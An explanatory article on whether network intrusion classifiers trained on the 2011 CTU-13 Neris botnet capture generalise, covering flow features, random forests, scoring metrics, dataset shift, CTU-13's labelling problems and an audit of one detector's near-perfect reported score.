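# Do network intrusion classifiers built on one botnet capture generalise, and how can their transfer to modern ransomware traffic be tested?

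## What is a network intrusion classifier, and what does it mean for one to generalise?

A network intrusion classifier is a program that sorts records of network traffic into malicious and benign. It is one kind of network intrusion detection system, a tool that monitors traffic at a gateway or router and raises an alert at signs of an attack. A learning algorithm derives the classifier's decision rule from example traffic that people have already labelled.

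Good labelled traffic is scarce, so researchers reuse the same few recordings. One popular choice is a recording of an infection with Neris, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines under one operator's control) that sent spam and faked clicks on advertisements. Researchers at the Czech Technical University recorded it in August 2011 for CTU-13, a collection of thirteen botnet recordings. Defenders today worry more about ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, often after copying the files out. Whether a high score on a 2011 botnet is evidence of how well a classifier would detect ransomware depends on how it classifies traffic and how its training traffic differs from the traffic it is later used on.

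### From packets to a verdict

Computers exchange data in packets, small chunks that each carry a header (sender, recipient, protocol) and usually some content. Storing every packet takes a lot of storage space, so most classifiers work on flows instead. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the internet standard for flow data, defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during a certain interval and have common properties. Traditionally, there are five of these properties: the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports (numbers that identify the program or service at each end) and the transport protocol. Grouping packets this way splits a conversation into two flows, one in each direction. Intrusion researchers often merge them into one bidirectional flow, as *A Feature-Rich Embedded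 NIDS with eBPF/XDP* (Wu et al., 2026) describes.

In an invented example, an office computer contacts a server abroad on port 443 and keeps the connection open for 150 seconds. Not counting the packets that open and close the connection, the computer sends 11 packets, one every 15 seconds, totalling 1,650 bytes. The server answers with 10 packets totalling 2,000 bytes. A flow exporter, the program that turns packets into flow records, discards the packets' contents and reduces the connection to one line listing the addresses, ports, protocol, start time, duration, and number of packets and bytes sent each way.

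Next, software computes features, the numbers the classifier takes as input. Here the mean outgoing packet is 150 bytes, the mean gap between outgoing packets is 15 seconds, and the ratio of bytes sent to bytes received is 0.825. Real tools compute dozens more. Careful researchers also discard some. Guerra-Manzanares and Huang (2026), in *Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection*, removed addresses, ports and timestamps because these describe one particular deployment. A classifier trained on them can memorise the infected machine's address.

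The features then go to a random forest, a popular classifier made of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that the algorithm chooses during training. At each step it takes a random handful of features, tries different cut-off values, and keeps the cut that best separates malicious training flows from benign ones. Separation is usually measured by Gini impurity, which equals 2*p*(1 − *p*) for a group with a share *p* of malicious flows, so it is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 for a pure group. Pinto, Vitorino and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained forests of 100 trees this way.

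Suppose one tree tests whether a flow lasted more than 100 seconds and, if it did, whether its mean outgoing packet is smaller than 200 bytes. A flow that meets both conditions reaches an endpoint, or leaf, where 45 of the 50 training flows were malicious, so the tree votes "malicious". Another tree, grown on other features, votes "benign". If 71 of 100 trees vote "malicious", the flow's score is 0.71, and a detector with an alarm threshold of 0.5 raises an alarm. A forest has no separate branch for unfamiliar traffic, so every flow ends in a leaf of every tree. Even a flow unlike anything in the training data therefore gets a score, possibly one near 0 or 1.

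A classifier can label a single flow or all of one machine's traffic over a period of time. Ongun, Sakharaov and colleagues (2019) tried both in *On Designing Machine Learning Models for Malicious Network Traffic Classification*. They used 26 features for each connection, and 756 when they aggregated a machine's traffic by port over 30 seconds.

Older detectors such as Snort and Suricata, two common open-source systems, compare traffic with signatures, which are hand-written descriptions of known attacks. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) describes such systems as accurate but weak against attacks that nobody has yet described. Anomaly detectors model normal traffic and flag departures from it, which causes false alarms because plenty of harmless behaviour is unusual. A classifier like the forest above needs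 examples of attacks, as a signature writer does, but it can also flag a flow that only resembles them, and the main difficulty is how close that resemblance must be.

### Scoring the verdicts

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 flows, of which 100 are malicious, with these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious flow | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) |
| Benign flow | 40 (false positives) | 9,860 (true negatives) |

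Recall is the share of malicious flows that trigger an alarm, here 80/100, or 0.80. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80/120, or 0.67. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.73, and is high only when both are high. The false positive rate is the share of benign flows that trigger an alarm, here 40/9,900, or 0.4%. The base rate is the share of all flows that are malicious, here 1%. When it falls, precision falls too, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

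Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 99.4% in this example, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.0%. Ongun and colleagues met the same problem in CTU-13, where their 30-second summaries held as few as one malicious item per 134 legitimate ones for Neris, and one per 401 for Rbot, another botnet in the collection. Accuracy exceeded 0.96 in all their experiments, while F1 fell as low as 0.58. F1 also depended heavily on the choice of features. On one Neris infection, the same type of forest scored 0.65 with single-connection features and 0.98 with the 30-second summaries.

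### What can change between training and use

Many published scores come from testing a classifier on flows chosen at random from the same recording as its training data. These in-distribution scores can overstate how well the classifier generalises, because one attack produces many near-identical flows and a random split puts some in the training set and some in the test set. Campos measured the effect on CIC-IDS2017, a widely used 2017 dataset of staged attacks. The best F1 for separating attacks from benign traffic was 0.997 with a random 70/30 split and 0.596 when whole attack campaigns were held out of training. Some of the held-out campaigns used attack tools absent from the training data, which accounts for part of the drop.

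Transfer is more demanding: a classifier must perform well, without retraining, on a malware family, network or period absent from training. A fair test needs a frozen detector, whose features, weights and alarm threshold do not change once the test data are open. Guerra-Manzanares and Huang followed this rule. They trained on one of four datasets of attacks on internet-connected devices, then tested on the other three with the threshold left at 0.5.

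Asking whether a classifier generalises requires specifying what differs between the traffic it was trained on and the traffic it is tested on. The malware family, a group of samples that share code and behaviour, may change. Neris sent spam, whereas the ransomware family LockBit encrypts files, and there is no reason to expect the same traffic from both. The network may change, for example from a university campus to a hospital, where the machines and users' habits are different. The year may also change, and harmless traffic changes over time as much as attacks do, because people adopt new services and software makers alter old ones.

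The tool that builds the flow records may also change. HERA, which Pinto and colleagues used, writes a new record every 60 seconds by default while a connection remains active. CICFlowMeter, the tool behind CIC-IDS2017, lets a flow run for 600 seconds by default, according to *Flow-Based Detection and Identification of Zero-Day IoT Cameras* (2025). The invented 150-second connection would produce three records in HERA and one in CICFlowMeter. A tree that tests for a duration above 100 seconds would match the CICFlowMeter record but none of the HERA records, even though the packets are identical.

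The choice of flow exporter can affect a classifier's measured performance. Pinto and colleagues used HERA to rebuild parts of two standard datasets from the original packets, and models trained on the rebuilt versions consistently did better than models trained on the originals. Campos repeated the held-out-campaign test on a version of CIC-IDS2017 with repaired flows and corrected labels, and the best F1 rose from 0.596 to 0.949. Because the labels changed as well as the flows, the improvement can't all be attributed to the exporter. Still, much of the apparent failure to generalise came from errors in the flows and labels.

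If a classifier is trained on Neris traffic from a Czech campus in 2011 and tested on LockBit traffic from a hospital in 2026, the malware family, network and year all change, and usually the flow exporter does too. If the score falls sharply, the drop alone doesn't show which change caused it.

### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians describe such changes through the joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) of the features *x* and the label *y*. Dataset shift occurs when this distribution differs between training and use. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) clarified inconsistent terminology and distinguished three main types of shift.

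Covariate shift is a change in P(*x*), the mix of feature values, while P(*y*|*x*), the chance that a flow with given features is malicious, stays the same. For example, if a university moves its lectures to video, long, high-volume flows that were rare in the training data become common. These flows are no more likely to be malicious than before, but the forest learned its cut-offs for them from only a few examples, so false alarms may increase.

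A change in class proportions, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, alters P(*y*) but not P(*x*|*y*). For example, a bot might send the same traffic as it did in training, but from one machine in 5,000 instead of one in 50. The classifier's recall and false positive rate would stay the same, but its precision would fall.

Concept shift is a change in what a feature implies. For example, in an old recording, only infected machines might contact an outside server at exact one-minute intervals. On a current network, monitoring agents and update checkers may do the same thing all day, so the regular timing is little evidence of infection.

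Researchers in the field use these terms more loosely than the definitions allow. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve "covariate shift" for problems where the features determine the class, but in network traffic the infection usually causes the flow. In *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026) apply "concept drift" to almost any change in traffic statistics over time. They include changes in benign traffic alone, which they describe as a common cause of sharp rises in false alarms.

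The distinctions still affect how drift can be detected. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) notes that a change in meaning can invalidate the decision boundary even when the observed data look exactly as before. Zha and colleagues built a system that checks unlabelled traffic for drift, which is attractive because labelling is expensive. But if P(*x*) stays constant, unlabelled traffic cannot reveal a change in P(*y*|*x*), so someone has to find out which flows were malicious.

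P(*x*) and P(*y*|*x*) can also change together. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered this rarer than the other cases and impossible to solve. They also named network intrusion detection as a field where an adversary can introduce any kind of shift. A new malware family on an unfamiliar network is likely to change both distributions, so this case may well be the norm in intrusion detection.

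### Training on one scenario, testing on one scenario

A scenario is one staged or observed infection together with the traffic around it. Two papers can both report results "on the Neris scenario" but describe quite different experiments.

One way to test generalisation is to train a classifier on a single scenario and test it on others. This can show how well patterns learned from one infection apply to others, provided the test scenarios are numerous and varied. If the classifier fails, an obvious possible cause is that its training data came from only one source, and the same algorithm might do better with more.

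In the other design, researchers build a detector from whatever data they like and test it on a single scenario. For example, *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) replayed the Neris packets across a virtual network to its own detector and, separately, to Suricata with the current community rules. Success in such a test shows that a detector can catch Neris on that campus and through that equipment, but not whether it can catch any other family. The comparison with Suricata also needs care because, as the paper acknowledges, only a rerun with the rules of August 2011 could show whether a Neris rule had lapsed or never existed.

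When training and test flows come from the same scenario, the score is in-distribution and gives no evidence of transfer. Ongun and colleagues instead trained on two of the three Neris scenarios in CTU-13 and tested on the third, in rotation, because random splitting would have left highly correlated data on both sides. With traffic summed over 30 seconds, F1 ranged from 0.94 to 0.98, which is good evidence that a random forest can recognise Neris in a scenario it wasn't trained on. But the botnet family, campus, year and measuring software were the same throughout. This was deliberate, because the team wanted similar attacks in training and test, and they left out botnets with only one scenario.

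### Sommer and Paxson's objection

Doubts about using machine learning to detect intrusions go back to Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's 2010 paper *Outside the Closed World*, which won a Test of Time Award (IEEE, 2020). They asked why machine learning had made so little headway in working intrusion detection systems when it was so successful at recommending products and filtering spam. Much of their answer concerned the closed-world assumption, which holds that the available examples cover every class that matters, so anything that does not match one class must belong to another. Attackers can violate this assumption by doing something unlike any of the examples. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is far better at finding things similar to what it has already processed than at finding something new.

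They added that errors are unusually harmful in intrusion detection. A poor book recommendation does little harm, but an analyst has to investigate each false alarm, and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. Normal traffic is also extremely diverse, so being unusual is a poor sign that traffic is malicious. In their summary of the argument, Ongun and colleagues also mention the lack of labelled data and of standard benchmarks for sound evaluation.

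Sommer and Paxson's argument was chiefly about anomaly detection, and it applies to some uses of classifiers more than others. They thought machine learning was good at tasks like recognising more Neris traffic after training on Neris, but doubted that it was suited to tasks like detecting ransomware after the same training. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* cites them to support the claim that behavioural detection with machine learning needs no prior knowledge of a threat, which is nearly the opposite of their position.

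Later criticism has focused more on the experiments themselves. Arp and colleagues, in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), described ten pitfalls and found them widespread even in papers from the leading conferences. The pitfalls include sampling bias, spurious correlations, neglect of base rates, and evaluation only in the laboratory. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends reading the list before designing any experiment, as a better use of a week than further tuning.

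## What does the CTU-13 Neris capture contain?

García, Grill and colleagues (2014) recorded CTU-13 because they wanted to compare botnet detectors on the same traffic and could find no public dataset that allowed it. Their paper, *An empirical comparison of botnet detection methods*, reviews eight existing datasets, none of which combined labelled botnet traffic, labelled normal traffic and the everyday traffic of a large network. The Stratosphere Laboratory, the group at the Czech Technical University (CTU) that maintains CTU-13, still presents it as the benchmark for new detection methods.

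### The testbed

The team infected virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside a real one. Each ran Windows XP with Service Pack 2, which García and colleagues say was the operating system that malware used most at the time. A network bridge connected each machine directly to the university network, so it had a campus address like any other computer.

The team recorded packets in two places. On the Linux computer that hosted the virtual machines, they captured only the bots' traffic, which they used to work out the labels. They also captured all traffic on a university router, and this recording became the dataset.

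The capture contains real malware attacking real targets. The team limited the bots' bandwidth but did not filter their traffic to the internet. They acknowledged that this might seem controversial but defended it as the best way to study real attacks.

CTU-13 contains thirteen scenarios, each with one malware sample. The scenarios last from a quarter of an hour to almost 67 hours. The samples came from seven families, and Neris appears in scenarios 1, 2 and 9.

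### Scenario 1

The team recorded scenario 1 on 10 August 2011. CTU's README file for the scenario lists one infected machine, SARUMAN. The first hour contains only background traffic. The team then started Neris and let it run until five minutes before the end, so the bot was active for about five of the 6.15 hours. It sent spam, faked clicks on advertisements, and contacted its command-and-control (C2) server, through which its operators directed it.

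The team also capped the bot's outgoing traffic at 20 kilobits (2.5 kilobytes) per second. This limited it to about 45 megabytes in five hours, and a single 50-kilobyte message would take at least 20 seconds to send. Flow durations, packet gaps and byte rates in scenario 1 therefore reflect the cap as well as the malware, so a classifier that learns to flag slow, long outgoing flows from this scenario may be detecting the cap.

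The capture contains far more campus traffic than bot traffic. Delplace, Hermoso and Anandita (2020), in *Cyber Attack Detection thanks to Machine Learning Algorithms*, counted 2,824,636 bidirectional flows from 542,093 source addresses. Half of the flows lasted less than a millisecond.

The published descriptions disagree about which protocol Neris used to receive commands. García and colleagues call it an IRC-based botnet, meaning one that takes commands over Internet Relay Chat, a text-chat protocol. According to the README, the bot received commands from its control server over HTTP, the protocol used for web pages. Delplace and colleagues reproduce the 2014 table that marks scenario 1 as IRC, but write in the text that the control channels used HTTP. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* repeats the IRC description.

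The README reads like a log from the day of the experiment, so it is the more reliable source, and anyone can check it against the bot's full packets, which are public. Whether the control traffic used IRC or HTTP affects what a detection means. Few office computers use IRC, so a detector can catch IRC control traffic by recognising the protocol alone, but it has to distinguish HTTP control traffic from web browsing.

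### Scenarios 2 and 9

Scenario 2, recorded the next day, was nearly a repeat, with the same virtual machine running Neris under the same 20-kilobit cap. CTU lists the duration as 3 hours and 51 minutes, while the 2014 paper gives 4.21 hours. The bot produced 20,941 bidirectional flows, about half as many as in scenario 1.

For Scenario 9, from 17 August, CTU lists ten infected machines and gives a timeline to the second. The team started the general recording at 12:01 and switched on the ten machines between 12:27 and 12:42 to learn how they behaved without malware. They infected SARUMAN at 14:24 and the other nine between 14:43 and 15:04, to imitate a real infection spreading. From 16:01 they changed the bandwidth limits several times, raising them to 100,000 kilobits per second by the end. They began shutting the machines down at 17:06.

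Each machine therefore carried Neris for between two and three hours. García and colleagues write that the bots sent more than 600 spam messages over five hours, but five hours is the length of the whole recording. The ten infections are not independent, because the machines ran the same malware on the same system at the same time. The early bandwidth limits applied only to SARUMAN, but from 16:37 all ten machines had the same limits.

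### How the team labelled the flows

García and colleagues labelled the flows in three passes. They first marked every flow as Background. They then relabelled as Normal any flows that matched filters for computers they knew and controlled, such as routers, proxies and their own laboratory machines. Finally, they marked as Botnet all traffic to or from an infected address.

The last rule is easy to apply but too broad. An infected computer still runs Windows, which sends its own packets, for instance to find other machines on the local network. Garcia and Valeros (2023), in *Towards a better labeling process for network security datasets*, warn that a model trained on such labels may learn to flag the operating system's harmless traffic. Sebastian Garcia is also the first author of the CTU-13 paper, which gives the warning some weight. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*,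 a survey of 89 collections, also object to treating everything from an infected host as malicious, for the same reason.

Incoming traffic is another problem. In the newer flow files, labels starting with "From-Botnet" mark flows the infected machine sent, and labels starting with "To-Botnet" mark flows unknown computers sent to it. CTU cautions that the incoming flows are not malicious in themselves. Some in scenario 9 are malicious but unrelated to Neris. At 13:01, more than an hour before the first infection, someone at a Russian address tried to log in to one of the clean machines through Windows Remote Desktop. CTU reports many such attempts. The 2014 rule has no time condition, so all of them would count as Botnet traffic, along with everything the ten machines sent before they were infected.

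The bidirectional file for scenario 1 also has finer labels. Delplace and colleagues found 113 different ones, describing the source or destination and the malware or application involved. According to the Stratosphere Laboratory's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its staff assigned labels by analysing the packets by hand. Researchers who want two classes have to merge these labels, and the result depends on how they do it. Ongun and colleagues instead used the list of botnet addresses and marked every connection from them as malicious for the whole scenario, though they noted that the attack was not active throughout. They could identify Rbot's attack by the victim's address because it flooded a single victim with traffic, but they had no similar way to identify the attack for Neris.

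### Normal and Background traffic

The Normal class is small and comes from very few computers. In scenario 1, CTU lists six normal hosts with a total of 30,258 outgoing flows. Three workstations produced 98.8% of these, and one of them is named after Grill, a co-author of the paper. The other three hosts are a web server, a name server and a Matlab server, which the README describes as less reliable examples of normal behaviour. In scenario 2, a single workstation produced 8,960 of the 9,082 normal flows. A false positive rate measured on this class therefore mostly shows how a detector classifies traffic from one to three people.

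Almost everything else is Background, which the Stratosphere Laboratory's *Datasets Overview* describes as traffic whose nature the makers do not know for sure. It makes up 95.4% of scenario 1 in the 2014 count. Most of it is presumably harmless, but a campus network in 2011 may well have had other infections. Researchers who treat Background as benign will count correct detections of those infections as false alarms, but excluding it leaves only a handful of known machines, without the variety that makes real network traffic hard to classify.

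### Which files are public

CTU publishes the bot's packets in full, along with the malware and labelled flow files for all traffic. It withholds the full packets recorded at the router because they contain private information about the network's users.

In July 2015 the laboratory added, as a compromise, shortened copies of the router recording. Garcia (2015), in *new dataset ctu 13 extended now includes pcap files of normal traffic*, describes cutting each packet to 54 bytes for TCP, 42 for UDP and 66 for ICMP, the three main protocols. This keeps the headers and removes almost all the content. The shortened files also omit a few packets of other kinds, including those that computers use to find each other on a local network.

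Researchers can run a modern flow exporter over the bot, normal and background traffic in these files if their features need only headers. They can't train a detector that reads packet contents, because only the bot's contents are public. Combining the bot's full packets with the truncated background packets would be a mistake even for simpler features, because the team recorded the bot-only file at the virtual machine and the other file at the router. The two can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to Neris.

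### One infection, several counts

The reported number of malicious records in these scenarios depends on who counted them and which tools they used. The table compares figures from García and colleagues, CTU's READMEs, and Ongun and colleagues.

| Neris scenario | One-way NetFlows, to and from the bots (2014 paper) | Bidirectional flows from the bots (READMEs) | Bro connections (Ongun and colleagues) |
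|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94,972 | 40,961 | 31,089 |
| 2 | 54,433 | 20,941 | 39,730 |
| 9 | 383,215 | 184,987 | 111,895 |

The 2014 figures are the highest because the team used one-way flows, and the address rule labels both directions of a conversation as Botnet. For the READMEs, CTU used bidirectional flows and counted only those started by the infected machines. Halving the 94,972 NetFlows in scenario 1 gives 47,486, and excluding conversations started by other machines would lower that further, so 40,961 is a plausible result.

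Ongun and colleagues used logs from the network monitor Bro, now called Zeek, instead of either set of flow files. Bro has its own rules for where a connection begins and ends. Its counts are 24% lower than the READMEs' counts in scenario 1, 40% lower in scenario 9 and almost twice as high in scenario 2. Neither source explains why the count is higher in scenario 2. Ongun and colleagues report that Bro logs every UDP packet separately, which may contribute to the difference by producing more records for a bot that makes many UDP requests.

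Other counting methods give much lower totals. When Ongun and colleagues summed traffic over 30-second windows, the 31,089 connections in scenario 1 became 569 malicious items. Together these cover 4.7 hours, which fits the README's account of when Neris was running. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* counts 646 malicious flows in its Neris test because it leaves out flows from the infected host that show no malicious behaviour.

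The share of malicious records in scenario 1 depends on the record format. It is 0.9% in NetFlows, about 1.5% in bidirectional flows and 0.7% in 30-second summaries. Precision depends on that share, so two papers can report different precision on "CTU-13 scenario 1" even if their detectors are equally good.

The paper's own tables also conflict. One gives 11,231,035 flows for scenario 1, while the label counts in another add up to 10,612,259. Scenarios 11 and 12 have identical label counts, although they contain different malware and lasted 16 and 73 minutes, so at least one row must be a copying error. In the Stratosphere Laboratory's *The CTU-13 Dataset*, the dataset's makers now advise against using these one-way NetFlows at all, because the bidirectional ones separate client from server, hold more information and have more detailed labels.

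### Neris as test data

García and colleagues, who made CTU-13, reserved Neris for testing, although many later researchers trained on it. They put scenarios 1, 2, 6, 8 and 9 in the test set and used the other eight for training and for choosing settings. The test set held Neris, Menti and Murlo, and the training set held Rbot, Virut, Sogou and NSIS.ay. They required that no family appear in both sets, so that the test would show whether a method could detect new behaviour. They also aimed to keep about 80% of the data for training, but the split was close to even by the flow totals in their table.

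This design is stricter than a random split, and it changes only the malware family. The campus, month, operating system and flow exporter stayed the same, so a poor score would be hard to attribute to an unfamiliar network. A good score would show transfer to new families on that campus, but transfer to other networks and later years would remain untested.

The team compared three detectors. The split mattered only for BClus, their own method, because it learns from labelled botnets. BClus sums each address's traffic over one minute and groups similar addresses into clusters. It then uses learned rules to decide which clusters belong to a botnet, and marks every flow in those clusters as Botnet. CAMNEP, also developed in Prague, is an anomaly detector that combines eight methods. It needs no labelled botnets, but it adapted to the network during the first 25 minutes of each scenario. BotHunter,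 from another group, uses a modified version of Snort to look for the typical stages of an infection, such as an incoming scan followed by a download and contact with a control server.

As a baseline, the team added a rule that labels everything Botnet. These are the F1 scores for the three Neris scenarios:

| Detector | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BClus | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
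| CAMNEP | below 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| BotHunter | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Always "Botnet" | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

A rule that labels all traffic as botnet without examining it beat all three detectors every time. This was mainly because the team left Background traffic out of the scoring, since nobody knew what it was, so the rule could make mistakes only on the few Normal machines. García and colleagues attribute the rule's success to this shortage of Normal traffic.

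Their metric also helped the rule. It scores addresses in five-minute windows, gives early detections extra weight, and divides the false alarms in each window by the number of normal addresses present. Flagging every normal machine therefore adds one false-positive point per window, however many there are. In scenario 1, the rule collected 65.5 points for true positives and 69 for false positives, giving a precision of 65.5/134.5, or 0.49, a recall of 1, and an F1 of 0.65. Scoring individual NetFlows instead, with Background treated as benign, gives the same rule a precision of 0.009 and an F1 of about 0.02.

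So the baseline's score of 0.65 does not indicate useful detection, and a detector that scores lower is not necessarily worse than having no detector. In scenario 1, BClus found the infected machine in fewer than half of the weighted windows and had a false alarm rate of about 40%, which is too high for use on a real network. CAMNEP raised very few false alarms but detected almost nothing.

BotHunter's score needs more caution. BotHunter reports infections rather than labelling flows, so the team matched each alert to one flow and marked all the others Normal. The metric requires a detection in every five-minute window, so a tool that reports an infection only once scores close to zero, although one correct alert may be all an administrator needs. However, BotHunter's rules dated from January 2013, 17 months after the capture, which gave it the advantage of hindsight.

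BClus's 0.48 is well below the F1 of 0.94 to 0.98 that Ongun and colleagues later reached on the same three scenarios. This is probably partly because their forests were trained on Neris, while BClus was trained only on other families. But the algorithm, the features and the unit of scoring also differed, so the gap does not show how much an unfamiliar family lowers the score.

García and colleagues noted a large difference in scores between scenarios 1 and 2, although they described the bot and the type and amount of its traffic as the same. They attributed the difference to the variability of Background traffic. However, scenario 2 was shorter and had 43% fewer Botnet NetFlows, so the amounts were less alike than they suggest. Even when Background traffic isn't scored, it can still affect whether a method detects the bot, because BClus groups the bot with whichever campus computers behave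 similarly in that minute, and CAMNEP judges what is unusual by what the rest of the network is doing.

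## What does a near-perfect score on Neris show?

In *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)*, the independent researcher Alonso Isidoro Román reports that his open-source detector, aRGus, achieved an F1 of 0.9985 on the packets of Neris scenario 1. The detector produced 646 true positives, 2 false positives and no false negatives. He designed it to run on hardware costing $150 to $200, for hospitals, schools and small firms that cannot afford commercial security products.

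Isidoro Román deserves credit for continuing to test after getting this score and for publishing later results that heavily qualify it. He also states that he has not tested aRGus on LockBit or any other ransomware family from after 2020. Most of the audit below relies on numbers he released.

### How aRGus reaches a verdict

aRGus assembles packets into flows and passes them to two detectors. One, the Fast Detector, applies four hand-written rules to a sliding ten-second window. The rules look for a machine that contacts many external addresses, opens several connections over SMB (the Windows file-sharing protocol), tries many ports, or has many connections abruptly reset. The cut-offs listed in *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* are 5 addresses, 3 SMB connections, 10 ports and a reset ratio of 20%.

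The other detector is a set of random forests for four classes of threat, including ransomware and denial-of-service floods. Isidoro Román trained them on synthetic data and kept the Neris packets out of training. He acknowledges that the separation is incomplete, because he used CTU-13's flow statistics to design the synthetic data.

Each detector gives a score between 0 and 1, and aRGus keeps the higher of the two.

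### The rules earned the score

The script computes the F1 by comparing the Fast Detector's logged alerts with the infected machine's address. It doesn't use the forests' predictions. On the same traffic, the forests flagged 12 flows with high confidence. Even if all 12 were among the 646, recall would be 1.9%.

In August 2026 Isidoro Román analysed the scores from the rules and the forests separately. aRGus flagged 945 flows as malicious, and the rules had scored all of them, with a mean of 0.750. The forests' mean score on those flows was 0.0745, as if about 7 trees in 100 had voted "malicious". *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* describes the learned detector as "effectively blind" on the labelled botnet.

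Other parts of the same paper still attribute the 646 detections to machine learning. An earlier post by the project's author, writing as alonso_isidoro, *Three Detection Paradigms. One Dataset. One Result*, did the same, but also warned that the test covered only one dataset and one botnet family.

It is unclear why the forests did so badly. The synthetic training data may simply not resemble Neris. The missing features may also be a cause, since aRGus computes only 28 of the 40 features the forests expect and fills in the other 12 with −9999. Every cut-off in the trees lies between 0 and 5.1, so a test on a missing feature sends all flows down the same branch. This is equivalent to giving every flow an extremely low value for that feature, which could easily bias the vote, although *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* treats the filler value as neutral. A rerun with all 40 features would help separate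 the two explanations.

For the question of whether learned classifiers generalise, then, the 0.9985 is almost irrelevant. It measures four rules that a person wrote.

### 646 out of how many?

Isidoro Román later counted 14,520 distinct conversations in the packet file, treating each unique combination of addresses, ports and protocol as one. Of these, 14,255 carry CTU's Botnet label. The 646 flows equal about 4.5% of the number of Botnet conversations, but this comparison is rough because one conversation can produce several flows.

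*ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* describes the 646 flows as those that show Neris's characteristic behaviour, and attributes the selection to the dataset's documentation. But CTU's README defines no such subset. A narrower selection than CTU's address rule is reasonable, since that rule also includes harmless traffic, but researchers have to make it before they run the detector and without using its alerts.

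It isn't clear that this happened. According to the paper, the figure of 646 comes from the scoring script, but the published command gives that script only the alert log and a total number of events. Neither input identifies the malicious flows. If the script only counts alerts involving the infected address, it can't count a malicious flow that raised no alert as a miss, and recall would be 1.0000 with even one correct alert. Publishing a list of the 646 flows, with the criterion used to choose them, would settle this.

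The 646 may also include many verdicts on the same few conversations. In the August run, aRGus exported 1,369 records covering 48 conversations, of which 32 were labelled Botnet. Zeek recorded 14,178 Botnet conversations from the same replay. Isidoro Román attributes the gap to aRGus's coarser flows, but *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* defines a flow by the same addresses, ports and protocol, so coarseness is a poor explanation. In earlier runs, aRGus's flow identifiers matched those from Zeek and Suricata for 788 to 1,029 flows per window, which suggests its export may be losing records.

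### The benign flows came from the infected machine

The evaluation counts 12,077 benign flows, two of which aRGus wrongly flagged. But only 265 of the file's 14,520 conversations lack the Botnet label. Those 265 would have to produce about 46 flows each, on average, to account for all the benign flows.

According to the README, CTU's public packet file contains only the bot's traffic. aRGus never processed the router recording, which includes other machines' traffic, so nearly all the "benign" flows must be the infected machine's own. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* also describes them as background traffic on the infected host.

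The 12,075 reported true negatives also seem to come from subtraction, since they equal the 12,723 events processed minus the 648 alerts. The published command uses a total of 19,135. If the script works by subtraction, that change alone would add 6,412 true negatives without aRGus processing any more flows. Isidoro Román reports that the F1 stayed the same across runs with four different totals, but F1 doesn't use true negatives, so this isn't evidence of stability on benign traffic.

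Both false positives came from routine announcements that the test setup's virtual network adapter sent to its local network. Nearly every packet in the capture involves the infected address, so the laboratory's own equipment was almost the only possible source of a false alarm. The false positive rate of 0.017% therefore can't be used to predict false alarms in a hospital or on a campus.

A trivial baseline that labels every conversation in the file as Botnet would have a precision of 14,255/14,520 (0.982), a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.991.

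### Five hours of traffic in forty seconds

Isidoro Román sent the capture to aRGus at nominal speeds of 10, 50 and 100 megabits per second, using tcpreplay, a tool that replays recorded packets onto a network. In one set of runs reported in *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)*, the slowest replay took about 40 seconds. The original infection lasted about five hours, so that replay was roughly 450 times faster.

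That could greatly affect rules that count events over ten seconds. If aRGus times packets by their arrival, as a live monitor normally would, one ten-second window holds about 75 minutes of the bot's original activity. Zeek counted 4,199 distinct destination addresses in the capture. Spread evenly over five hours, that is about 2.3 new addresses every ten seconds, below the listed cut-off of 5, but in the replay it is more than 1,000.

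Bots tend to work in bursts, so the rule would probably have fired at the original speed too, though perhaps much less often. Measuring the difference would require a replay at that speed.

### Two descriptions of Neris

*ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* describes Neris as a botnet that takes commands over IRC, moves to other machines through SMB, and makes abnormal DNS queries. The CTU README instead lists HTTP as the control protocol and doesn't mention movement to other machines.

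Isidoro Román notices the conflict over HTTP and quotes the README, but he argues that Zeek's log of protocol irregularities also confirms IRC. He finds signs of SMB movement in the same log. It has 30 entries for invalid IRC commands and 33 for an unknown authentication type in DCE-RPC, a protocol that Windows programs use to call functions on other computers.

This is weak evidence. An invalid IRC command means that Zeek tried to parse some traffic as IRC and failed, which can also happen with traffic that isn't IRC. DCE-RPC has many ordinary uses, and an unfamiliar authentication type does not show that malware copied itself anywhere. Zeek's other logs fit the README well. They record 1,377 HTTP requests, 300 of them to one suspected control server, and 82 spam sessions.

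The disagreement matters because SMB movement is the main link that *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* draws between Neris and ransomware. The paper treats detection of behaviour "associated with ransomware propagation" as validated, but if Neris did not spread over SMB in this capture, there was no such spread to detect. Counting alerts separately for each of the four rules would show how much the SMB rule contributed. The bot's full packets are public, so anyone can check what triggered that rule.

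### Suricata and Zeek on the same packets

Isidoro Román also ran two established tools on the capture. One of them, Suricata, used 50,010 community rules downloaded in May 2026, including 475 for botnets and their control channels, and raised no alerts. He suspected that the live replay had lost packets, so he had Suricata read the file directly, with checksum validation off, and it again raised no alerts.

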